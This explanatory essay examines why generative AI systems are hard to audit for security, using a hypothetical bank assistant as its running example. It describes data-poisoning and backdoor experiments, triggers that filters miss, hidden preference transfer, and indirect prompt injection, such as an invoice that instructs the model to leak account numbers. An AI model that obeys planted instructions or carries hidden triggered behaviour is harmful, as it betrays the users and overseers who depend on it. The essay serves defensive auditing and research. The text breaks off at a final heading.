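# Why generative AI is hard to audit for security: third-party data, neural network complexity and transparency

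## What makes generative AI opaque, and why does that matter for security?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of examples and uses them to produce text, images, audio or computer code. Its best-known form, the large language model, runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies increasingly connect these models to their own files, databases and email, and then have to find out whether an outsider could abuse the connection. They usually do this with a security audit, a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards. Auditors have decades of practice with ordinary software, but generative AI is harder to audit because it is opaque. Auditors either cannot get the facts they need to judge the system or cannot understand the facts they get.

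### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation loosely modelled on the brain. The software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Layers of simple units then multiply these numbers by other numbers, add up the results and pass each sum through a non-linear function, so doubling an input need not double the output. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

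The multipliers, called weights, determine what the network computes, and a large model has billions of them. They start as random values and training changes them bit by bit, so nobody sets them by hand.

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet. For each passage, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

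new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Pretraining repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Some of this material is example answers for the network to imitate. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and the training program makes high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning changes the weights that pretraining produced and does not create a separate set of rules that someone could read.

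Engineers turn the model into a product by surrounding it with ordinary software: a chat window, filters on what goes in and out, and very often retrieval and tools. Retrieval searches for documents and places them in the model's input. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to query a database or send a message. Many businesses that deploy such a product never hold the model's weights. They use a hosted model, which means their software sends text to someone else's servers and gets text back.

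### What an auditor has to establish

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated security claim about a system is true. The claim has to come first, because "the system is secure" is too vague to test against evidence. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, uses the customary security goals of confidentiality (nobody gets at data without permission), integrity (data are correct and free of tampering) and availability (the system works when people need it).

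Staff at a hypothetical bank use an assistant to sort out disputed payments. The assistant runs on a hosted model that the bank rents and cannot inspect. When an employee asks about a dispute, the assistant retrieves the supplier's invoices and letters, uses a tool to look up the customer's record, and drafts a reply to the supplier. An auditor has to support the claim that no supplier document can make the assistant reveal customer records.

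That claim is about confidentiality, but the problem would start with integrity. A supplier, or a criminal who has broken into a supplier's email account, could hide a sentence in an invoice that instructs the assistant to copy the customer's account details into its reply. The model receives the invoice and the bank's own instructions as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow the hidden instruction instead of the bank's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

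Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 ordinary invoices through the assistant and no record leaks. If each invoice had a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of 10,000 clean results would be (1 − p) to the power of 10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. She can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 invoices of this kind would cause a leak. This is decent evidence about ordinary invoices, but it doesn't establish the bank's claim that there will be no leaks, and a criminal does not pick invoices at random. Berghoff and colleagues note that, for networks in general, inputs that cause a malfunction rarely turn up by chance, yet attackers can search for them efficiently.

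What other evidence the auditor can gather depends on her access, which comes in three kinds:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- White-box access is permission to examine and run the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a given input) and the gradients (the slopes that training uses), and to fine-tune the model.
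- Outside-the-box access is permission to see the data, code, documents and internal test results behind the model.

### The same claim about ordinary software

If the bank had written a conventional program for this job, the auditor could read its source code. She would look for every route by which a customer record could get into a reply, and check whether anything in a supplier's file can influence that route. If nothing can, the claim holds for every possible document, which she could not establish by testing any number of invoices.

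Most programs consist largely of other people's code, so she would also ask for a list of components and compare each version on it with public records of known flaws. Then she would rebuild the program from its source and compare the result, byte for byte, with the copy that the bank runs. A match shows that the code she read is the code in use. (It takes a disciplined build process to get one, since stray timestamps are enough to spoil the comparison.)

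A reviewer of ordinary software can read any line they doubt, and that line has a meaning because a programmer wrote it for a purpose. Reviewers still often miss things, and a program of several million lines is too large for one person to review.

The code that fetches documents and checks logins for the bank's assistant is still software of this kind. If that code never let the model see a customer's record and a supplier's document together, the auditor could support the claim without understanding the network. But the assistant needs both to do its job, so the claim depends on what the network does with them.

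### Secrecy, lost history and complexity

The model's developer has some of the information that an auditor lacks. Developers differ a good deal in what they publish, but outsiders generally know little about how companies build, test and safeguard the most advanced models. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets. Even so, the bank's auditor may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on, or what the developer's testers found when they tried to make it follow planted instructions.

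Berghoff and colleagues give reasons to doubt that secrecy hampers attackers as much as auditors. An attacker without access to a network's internals can train a substitute on similar data and develop an attack against it that often works on the original too. They also found no general defence that held up once attackers knew how it worked, and they advise assuming that attackers will usually find out. Their evidence comes mainly from image recognition, so applying it to a bank's assistant would require further testing. Still, missing information hampers the auditor more, because she has to vouch for every document while an attacker needs only one that works.

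Other facts are missing because nobody knows them. Developers do not write the training text and often cannot say who wrote it or who altered it before they received it. Berghoff and colleagues noted in 2020 that developers commonly saved money by obtaining whole data sets and trained networks from outside, sometimes from untrustworthy sources. Even a trustworthy source may supply data that someone tampered with before the source acquired them. Cryptography can show that a file has not changed since its owner signed it, but not whether anyone altered it earlier. This matters for security because of data poisoning, in which an attacker places material in training data to make the trained model misbehave.

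The neural network itself is another source of opacity. Berghoff and colleagues give figures for BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by present standards. It has about 345 million weights in 24 layers. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, but this allows up to 2^7680 different inputs, a number with more than 2,300 digits, so training and testing together cover almost none of them.

Size is only part of the difficulty. Anyone who holds a network's weights could write out every multiplication it performs. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but denies that the resulting expression can, in general, be read in a way that lets anyone understand how the parts contribute to the output. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests why. Developers choose the architecture, the learning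 method and the data, but not the final values of the weights. The weights interact non-linearly, and many networks learn abstract representations that do not correspond to individual weights, so looking up a weight's value does not reveal them. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows a similar case from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it.

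*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is well understood, and that students in a first machine learning course often program it themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) nevertheless calls the learning process opaque, and argues that full access to the learning mechanism does not make it transparent. These views conflict less than they seem to. The update rule fits on one line, but reading it does not show what will emerge from applying it repeatedly to billions of weights. For an auditor, this means that a developer who publishes a model's weights removes one kind of secrecy but leaves the network as hard to interpret as before.

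### Opaque in practice or in principle?

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article "How the machine 'thinks'" gives the best-known classification of opacity in machine learning. It distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that arises from how learning algorithms work at a useful scale. Secrecy fits the first category and neural network complexity fits the third. Technical illiteracy is a real obstacle for a bank's managers but a minor one for an audit, since the bank can hire experts. Lost data history fits none of the categories, because it can be missing without anyone concealing it and experts cannot supply it.

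In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on Burrell to draw a different distinction. Some systems are understandable in principle but not in practice, because they have too many connections for a person to examine, or because developers retrain them within weeks or months, before anyone can finish a full review. Others are opaque in principle, meaning that no user or developer is in a position to understand them. Wood and Rebera argue that language models are opaque in both ways. They consider them opaque in principle mainly because training sets part of the program without a person overseeing it, or necessarily knowing which parts came from human choices and which from the data.

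Nobody designed the internal workings of a generative AI model, so there is no documentation of them to consult, but they may still be understandable. Physiologists understand a good deal about the human liver, which nobody designed either.

Humphreys gives a more careful definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them impossible. The bank's assistant is therefore more opaque to the bank's auditor than to the developer's engineers, who may themselves know nothing about the bank's suppliers. Zednik adds that this impossibility is practical rather than logical. It depends on time, money and computing power, so better techniques can reduce it. He also counts auditors among the groups that need their own kind of explanation.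 The bank's auditor needs to know whether text in a document can redirect a tool, and has no use for an account of every weight.

Zednik's reading is more useful for security because it focuses on what would remove each obstacle. A contract or a law can end secrecy, but no amount of money can recover a record that nobody kept. How well auditors can overcome complexity depends on tools that researchers are still developing, so it is too early to call that obstacle permanent.

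*Grounds for trust* (2019) describes an older dispute about computer simulations, in which one side treats opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering and Humphreys attributes it to human limits. Both are partly right about generative AI, because better engineering practice would preserve the history of data and models but would not make the weights interpretable.

### The warning of 2020

Berghoff and colleagues wrote that a sufficiently knowledgeable programmer can understand a traditional program, but no human can directly translate a deep network's internal representation into terms that explain its operation. People can therefore detect attacks on a network essentially only through its incorrect behaviour, not by inspecting the model, and that behaviour may itself be hard to notice. Their example is a traffic-sign network that an attacker has trained to classify a stop sign as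 a speed limit of 100 whenever the sign has a yellow sticky note on it. The network classifies ordinary signs correctly, so ordinary tests do not reveal the attack.

The warning is six years old and was mainly about image recognition, but it has held up so far. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), a review with contributions from 75 experts, still called the techniques for explaining a general-purpose model's outputs "severely limited". In 2026, researchers still have a poor understanding of how these models work internally, and tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

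Berghoff and colleagues recommend using the least complex model that does the job. They observe that on tabular data, which is common in finance, decision trees and lists of rules often perform better than complex networks and are far easier to read. The bank could follow that advice for credit scoring, but not for an assistant that has to make sense of whatever a supplier writes. For cases like that, they advise documenting training and evaluation thoroughly, protecting every intermediate result against tampering, and using data that a trustworthy party has certified. The auditor would then rely on records of how the developer made the model instead of inspecting the model itself, but she can't get those records because the developer keeps them secret or the data's history has been lost.

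## Why is training data from other parties hard to audit?

Even if a developer handed over every file used to train a model, an auditor would struggle to tell whether anyone had tampered with them. The files hold far more text than any team could read. Filters can also miss tampering, as some recent experiments have produced training text that changes a model's behaviour even though filters find almost nothing wrong with it.

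The bank's auditor has to care about this because the assistant runs on weights that such text shaped. (The invoices that the assistant reads while working are a separate problem, since they leave the weights unchanged.)

### Where the data come from

Third-party data influences a model through five main routes, which differ in who can alter the data and what anyone can find out about it afterwards.

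| Route | Who controls it | What record usually survives | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Site owners and their visitors write the pages, a crawling organisation copies them, and the developer decides which copies to keep | The address, the date and the copied page, but rarely the author of each passage | The raw crawl, the filtering code and a list of what it removed |
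| Licensed or shared collections | The compiler, and any earlier compilers whose work it includes | A licence or contract and perhaps a description | The chain of sources back to the original authors, with a signed copy from each step |
| Hired annotators | A contractor and its workers | Instructions, payments and sometimes a worker number for each answer | A link from every example to the person who wrote it, and the results of spot checks |
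| Text generated by other models | Whoever ran the other model and wrote its instructions | The text itself; the model's version and instructions only if someone kept them | The generating model, its full instructions and the filters that its output went through |
| Base models that others trained | The base model's developer | The weights and whatever the developer published about them | The same evidence about the base model's own data |

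Most text for pretraining comes from web crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, an organisation that copies pages from across the web, supplied 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training set, and all the documents in two others. Site owners do not write everything on their sites. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a late 2025 crawl.

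A crawl leaves a copy of the pages, but some datasets contain only web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy some of those addresses and control what later downloads contained. Two developers using the same dataset may therefore have trained on different text.

Even datasets that somebody compiled on purpose can be hard to trace. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to trace 44 widely used fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 datasets, 450 of them in the Flan Collection alone. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data, more than 70% of the popular datasets had no stated licence. Of the licences they checked on Hugging Face, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often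 a more permissive one. By searching papers and code repositories, they cut the share of missing licences from 72% to 30%.

A licence is a short, legally important fact that the author meant everyone to see, so if repackaging loses it, less conspicuous facts, such as who edited which example, have probably gone too. A wrong licence is a legal problem, though, and does not mean that anyone tampered with the data. The survey is also three years old and covers only fine-tuning data, so it's weak evidence about text that developers buy under private contracts.

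A company that fine-tunes another developer's base model inherits all these gaps. It may have complete records of the few thousand examples it added but none of the billions of documents used to train the base model. If the base model was also trained on text generated by another model, an auditor would have to trace that model's training data too.

### How a network learns a backdoor

An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer's computers, because the developer collects the planted material and trains the model on it as usual. Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger for the traffic-sign network was a yellow sticky note, and for a language model it can be a phrase.

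Suppose a few hundred training documents contain a phrase that occurs nowhere else and is always followed by gibberish. When training reaches one of these documents, the network gives the gibberish a very low probability, so the loss is high and the update moves the weights towards predicting gibberish after that phrase. The next poisoned document moves them further. Documents without the phrase do little to reverse this, because the network can predict normal text well and still predict gibberish after the phrase.

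This account suggests that the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the training data. Researchers had mostly assumed that the share mattered more, and that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison a dataset of 260 billion, so the attack would become less practical as models grew.

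### The 250-document experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

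The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

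They also tested a more specific behaviour than gibberish, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they started from a version of Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved halfway through its pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

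Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the switch to German worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset held 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

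"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with the amount of clean data, not that 250 is a fixed threshold. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs, changing only the size of the training steps moved the number needed from 20 to 90. Putting many poisoned examples into the same update also raised the number. Souly and colleagues guess that this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned material.

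The researchers acknowledge the main limits of their experiments. They planted simple behaviours, so it is still unknown whether complicated ones need more documents, and they did not put their pretrained models through realistic fine-tuning afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model was much smaller than today's most advanced ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. The bank's auditor, who is worried about stolen data, has reason to take poisoning seriously, but the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make the assistant leak customer records.

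### A more dangerous behaviour

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the closest test so far of a harmful action. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

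The backdoor survived all the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking detail of the user's request, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other material the agent read, the largest model produced the command for only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and models trained without poisoned data never produced it.

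This attack was much bigger than the one Souly and colleagues studied, since a 0.1% share is roughly half a million of these documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times 250, the rare string triggered the command for only 1.4% of requests, though that figure comes from a single training run. So 250 documents won't necessarily be enough for every backdoor. But Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't settle whether the number of documents or their share of the text matters for this kind of behaviour.

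### What an auditor can learn from a sample

Imagine that the developer lets the auditor read anything she likes in a dataset of 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, which is an assumption, there are 260 million of them. Suppose that 250 are poisoned. The probability p that a random document is poisoned is about one in a million, and the chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one is

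1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the result for several sample sizes. The last column shows the result if a reviewer recognises only one poisoned document in ten, which has the same effect as dividing p by ten.

| Documents in the sample | Chance that it contains poison | Chance of noticing, if reviewers recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 62% | 9% |
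| 3,100,000 | 95% | 26% |

At one minute per document, 3.1 million documents would take about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of one person's working time. If the dataset had 10 trillion tokens and still only 250 poisoned documents, even a sample of a million would contain one only about 2.5% of the time. (Nobody has shown publicly that 250 would be enough at that size.)

A clean sample also doesn't rule out a dangerous number of poisoned documents. As with the invoices, finding none in a sample of 10,000 rules out only poisoning rates above about 3 in 10,000. A set of 260 million documents could therefore still contain about 78,000 poisoned ones, more than 300 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

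Sampling works well for finding common problems, such as personal data or poor translations, but badly for finding something an attacker deliberately made rare. Software can read the whole dataset, but false alarms then become the problem. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce 260,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, they would make up less than one in a thousand of the flagged documents, and someone would still have to recognise them.

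### Poison that filters cannot see

Poisoned data is easiest to recognize when it contains something odd, such as a strange phrase or a harmful answer, but attacks don't always need an odd phrase. In the fine-tuning experiments of *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, so auditors would have no suspicious word to search for. Only 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of about 91%. The answers the attacker wants the model to give may still look strange, and a filter could search for those.

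Other work suggests that sometimes neither the question nor the answer in a training example shows what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

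One explanation is that making the teacher model favour cats also slightly changes how likely it is to produce particular numbers. A student model that learns to reproduce those changes may also pick up the preference. No single list of numbers means "cat", so a reviewer who reads the lists one by one would find no sign of the preference.

There is a serious dispute about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and varied the training method. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The student picked up the preference most strongly when the add-on was medium-sized, and not at all when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one setting, a student named wolves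 in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them. Cloud and colleagues had already found that the effect largely failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

These findings suggest that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable attack, but they don't rule it out, since commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues could not examine those results because the service's methods are not public.

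By then, a related but less fragile method had appeared. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that many developers have used for fine-tuning. A teacher model, told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers to the instructions. The researchers then deleted every answer in which keyword searches or another model could detect the target. The remaining data seemed only to teach a model to be brief. For example, one instruction is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

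Models from several companies still picked up the preference. When asked for its favourite in the relevant category, GPT-4.1 trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3 named Reagan 80% of the time and Catholicism 64% of the time. Models trained on clean answers almost never named either.

Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences that work on the data. Some were unrealistically strong, such as one that gave a capable model a full description of the attack, including the target, and told it to remove suspicious examples. The model found less than 6% of the poisoned examples. A simpler filter that looked for unusual word frequencies flagged 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples and 3.6% of the examples in a clean set, which is little better than chance. Both kinds of filter had caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a visible trigger. Having another model reword every answer helped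 somewhat, lowering the figure for Reagan to 60% and for Catholicism to 44%. Only a classifier trained on real examples of the poison removed a target completely, and it did so for one target out of four.

The attack's weakness is that its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for triggers. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, and in most of the experiments every example was poisoned. An anonymous author on the web could hardly poison such a large share of a training set, but a company that sells model-written training data could, as could an employee who controls the instructions to the generating model.

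A preference for Reagan is also a mild harm, and Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. But their result means that an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a dataset can't conclude that training on it is safe. The auditor would also have to know which model wrote the text and what instructions it was given, neither of which is in the text.

### What safeguards achieve

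Developers don't train on everything they collect, and an attacker cannot count on a poisoned page reaching the model. Graf and colleagues put numbers on this for comments on web pages by simulating the whole process, without posting anything on real sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For a poisoned comment to enter the training data, the page must have a comment section (3.4%), the comment must remain when the page is converted to plain text (71.9%), and the page must pass the developer's filters for format, language and quality (5.5%). About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. They probably overestimate the success rate, because they treat every comment section as open, but many sites require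 a login or have moderators who delete spam.

The same method showed that advertisements are not a workable route for poisoning, because the crawler did not save their text. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, did not affect the comments, probably because it compared whole documents and each comment sat on a different page. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. This removed poison that looked unnatural, including the kind meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims remained recognisable.

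Developers can also choose their sources more carefully, but reputable sources can still contain manipulated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia (cited in Souly et al.). A developer that used only sources like Wikipedia would also lose nearly all its data, since Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

Fine-tuning data are easier to protect because the developer decides who supplies them. Access controls, a record of who wrote each example and a limit on how much comes from any one supplier should make an attack like Phantom Transfer much harder. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write these data, but that researchers have studied this less than attacks through the web. There is little evidence on how often such infiltration could succeed.

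Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened the backdoors they had planted with poisoned data, in some cases slowly and in others almost completely. Examples that targeted the hidden behaviour worked faster. After they fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-3.5 on about 100 German questions with English answers, it switched to German in fewer than 30% of cases, and the same treatment brought Pythia's rate close to zero. But choosing those examples required knowing that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German. A developer who doesn't know which behaviour to correct would have to rely on luck or very broad training.

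For other behaviours, evidence conflicts on whether later training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one company over another, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. Larger models kept less of the preference, with about 40% of the effect remaining in a model with 65 million weights and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived clean training and was stronger in larger models. Both results may be right, because a general preference affects many answers that fine-tuning can change, whereas a triggered command never comes up in clean data. If so, later training protects best against influences that appear in everyday use, which testers already had a fair chance of finding.

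All these researchers could measure what later training removed because they had planted the poison and knew what to look for. The bank's auditor would not know the trigger, or whether there was one. She could question the model at length, but this was unreliable when Draganov and colleagues tried it. Direct questions raised suspicion in every test of a model that always favoured Reagan, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. They worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Cryptographers have also proved that for certain networks someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in checking an agent's actions before it takes them, since a hidden command is harmless until something runs it.

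## How do outside data and services change a system after it has been audited?

Poisoned training data alters a model's weights before an audit begins, and the weights then stay the same until someone retrains the model. The rest of the bank's assistant keeps changing. Suppliers send new invoices every day, engineers install updates, and the company that hosts the model can replace it. The auditor tested the assistant in one particular week, so she also has to work out which later changes would make her findings out of date.

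### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer of the bank disputes a payment to a supplier called Harlow, and an employee asks the assistant to deal with it. The bank's program first assembles a prompt from the bank's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. It then searches the document store, adds Harlow's recent invoices and a letter, and sends everything to the hosted model.

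The model outputs a request to look up the customer. The program runs the lookup, adds the customer's record to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The model's next output is a request for the refund terms on Harlow's website, and the program adds that page too. On the third round, the model writes a reply to Harlow. The employee reads it and sends it through an email connector, which is ready-made software that links the assistant to another service.

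Several outside parties had a chance to influence that reply:

| Input | Who can alter it | What the auditor could have tested beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and letters | The supplier, or anyone who has broken into its email account | Old documents and the attacks she knew about, but nothing that arrived later |
| Web pages | The site's owner, anyone who can post on it and anyone who breaks into it | The page as it stood that day |
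| Free text in customer records | The customer, and employees who add notes | Existing records, and test records with planted instructions |
| Connectors and what they return | The companies that run the connected services | Each connector's permissions and some sample results |
| Software packages | Their maintainers, and anyone who steals a maintainer's password | The exact versions installed at the time |
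| The hosted model | The company that hosts it | The version on offer at the time, through inputs and outputs only |

### Why an invoice can give orders

Databases once had a similar problem. A criminal could type a database command into the "name" box of a web form, and a badly written program would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with gaps, and the database treats whatever fills them as data.

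Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, explain why this solution is hard to apply to language models. It requires a precise line between commands and data, but a language model can pick up a task from examples in its input, so any part of the text may act as an instruction. It also limits a program to queries written in advance, but people use language models because they want to make new requests.

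Developers mark which parts of the text come from the bank and which come from a document, and they train models to give the bank's instructions priority. But the marks are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency. If Harlow's invoice contains a hidden instruction to put the customer's account number in the "reference" line of the reply, the model will probably ignore it, but no rule in the network guarantees that.

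Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own GPT-4 test applications. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, and it followed hidden instructions on that page. An attacker could also send the instructions by email, hide them in an image or trick users into pasting them.

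Greshake and colleagues described a two-stage attack in which a short instruction directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. This is hard to audit because an invoice, for example, might contain only a request to open a web page, and the attacker can change that page after the auditor has checked it.

### How often the attack works

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the model take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

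These rates probably overstate the danger to the bank from any single attempt. Participants could see the conversation up to where their text went in, and they knew which action they had to cause. A criminal would have to find out how the bank's assistant works. But a criminal can keep trying, and successes in the competition rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, includes results from a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous Opus model and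 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 0.2% rate held for the bank's assistant, a criminal could expect one success for about every 500 planted invoices.

Most of the evaluations in the system card are Anthropic's own. Gray Swan has since started an independent tracker, which also shows that attackers' success rates vary widely between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

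Results for the same model also vary a lot between environments. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A bank that chose this model for its coding result and later let it operate a web browser would be relying on a test that didn't cover browser use.

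The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The result is impressive, but it has the same limits as the 10,000 clean invoices, and 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true attack success rate of about 2%. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Twelve connectors

Connectors add another difficulty, because someone can switch them on or off after the audit. Each one has two settings, so two connectors give four configurations, three give eight, and twelve give

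2^12 = 4,096

At one working day per configuration, testing them all would take about 16 years. A thirteenth connector would double the number.

The auditor can greatly reduce the number of combinations she has to check by sorting the connectors according to what they would give an attacker. To steal a record through the assistant, an attacker needs a way to get text in, access to private data and a way to get the data out, so she can concentrate on combinations that provide all three. There are only 220 ways to choose three connectors from twelve, and many of those would be harmless.

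This shortcut works only if she knows everything each connector can do. A calendar stores private data, but it also accepts text from anyone who can send an invitation, and the assistant can send data out in its own invitations. Switching on a connector also adds its description to the text the model reads, so the model might respond differently to an invoice it handled safely before.

### The LiteLLM break-in

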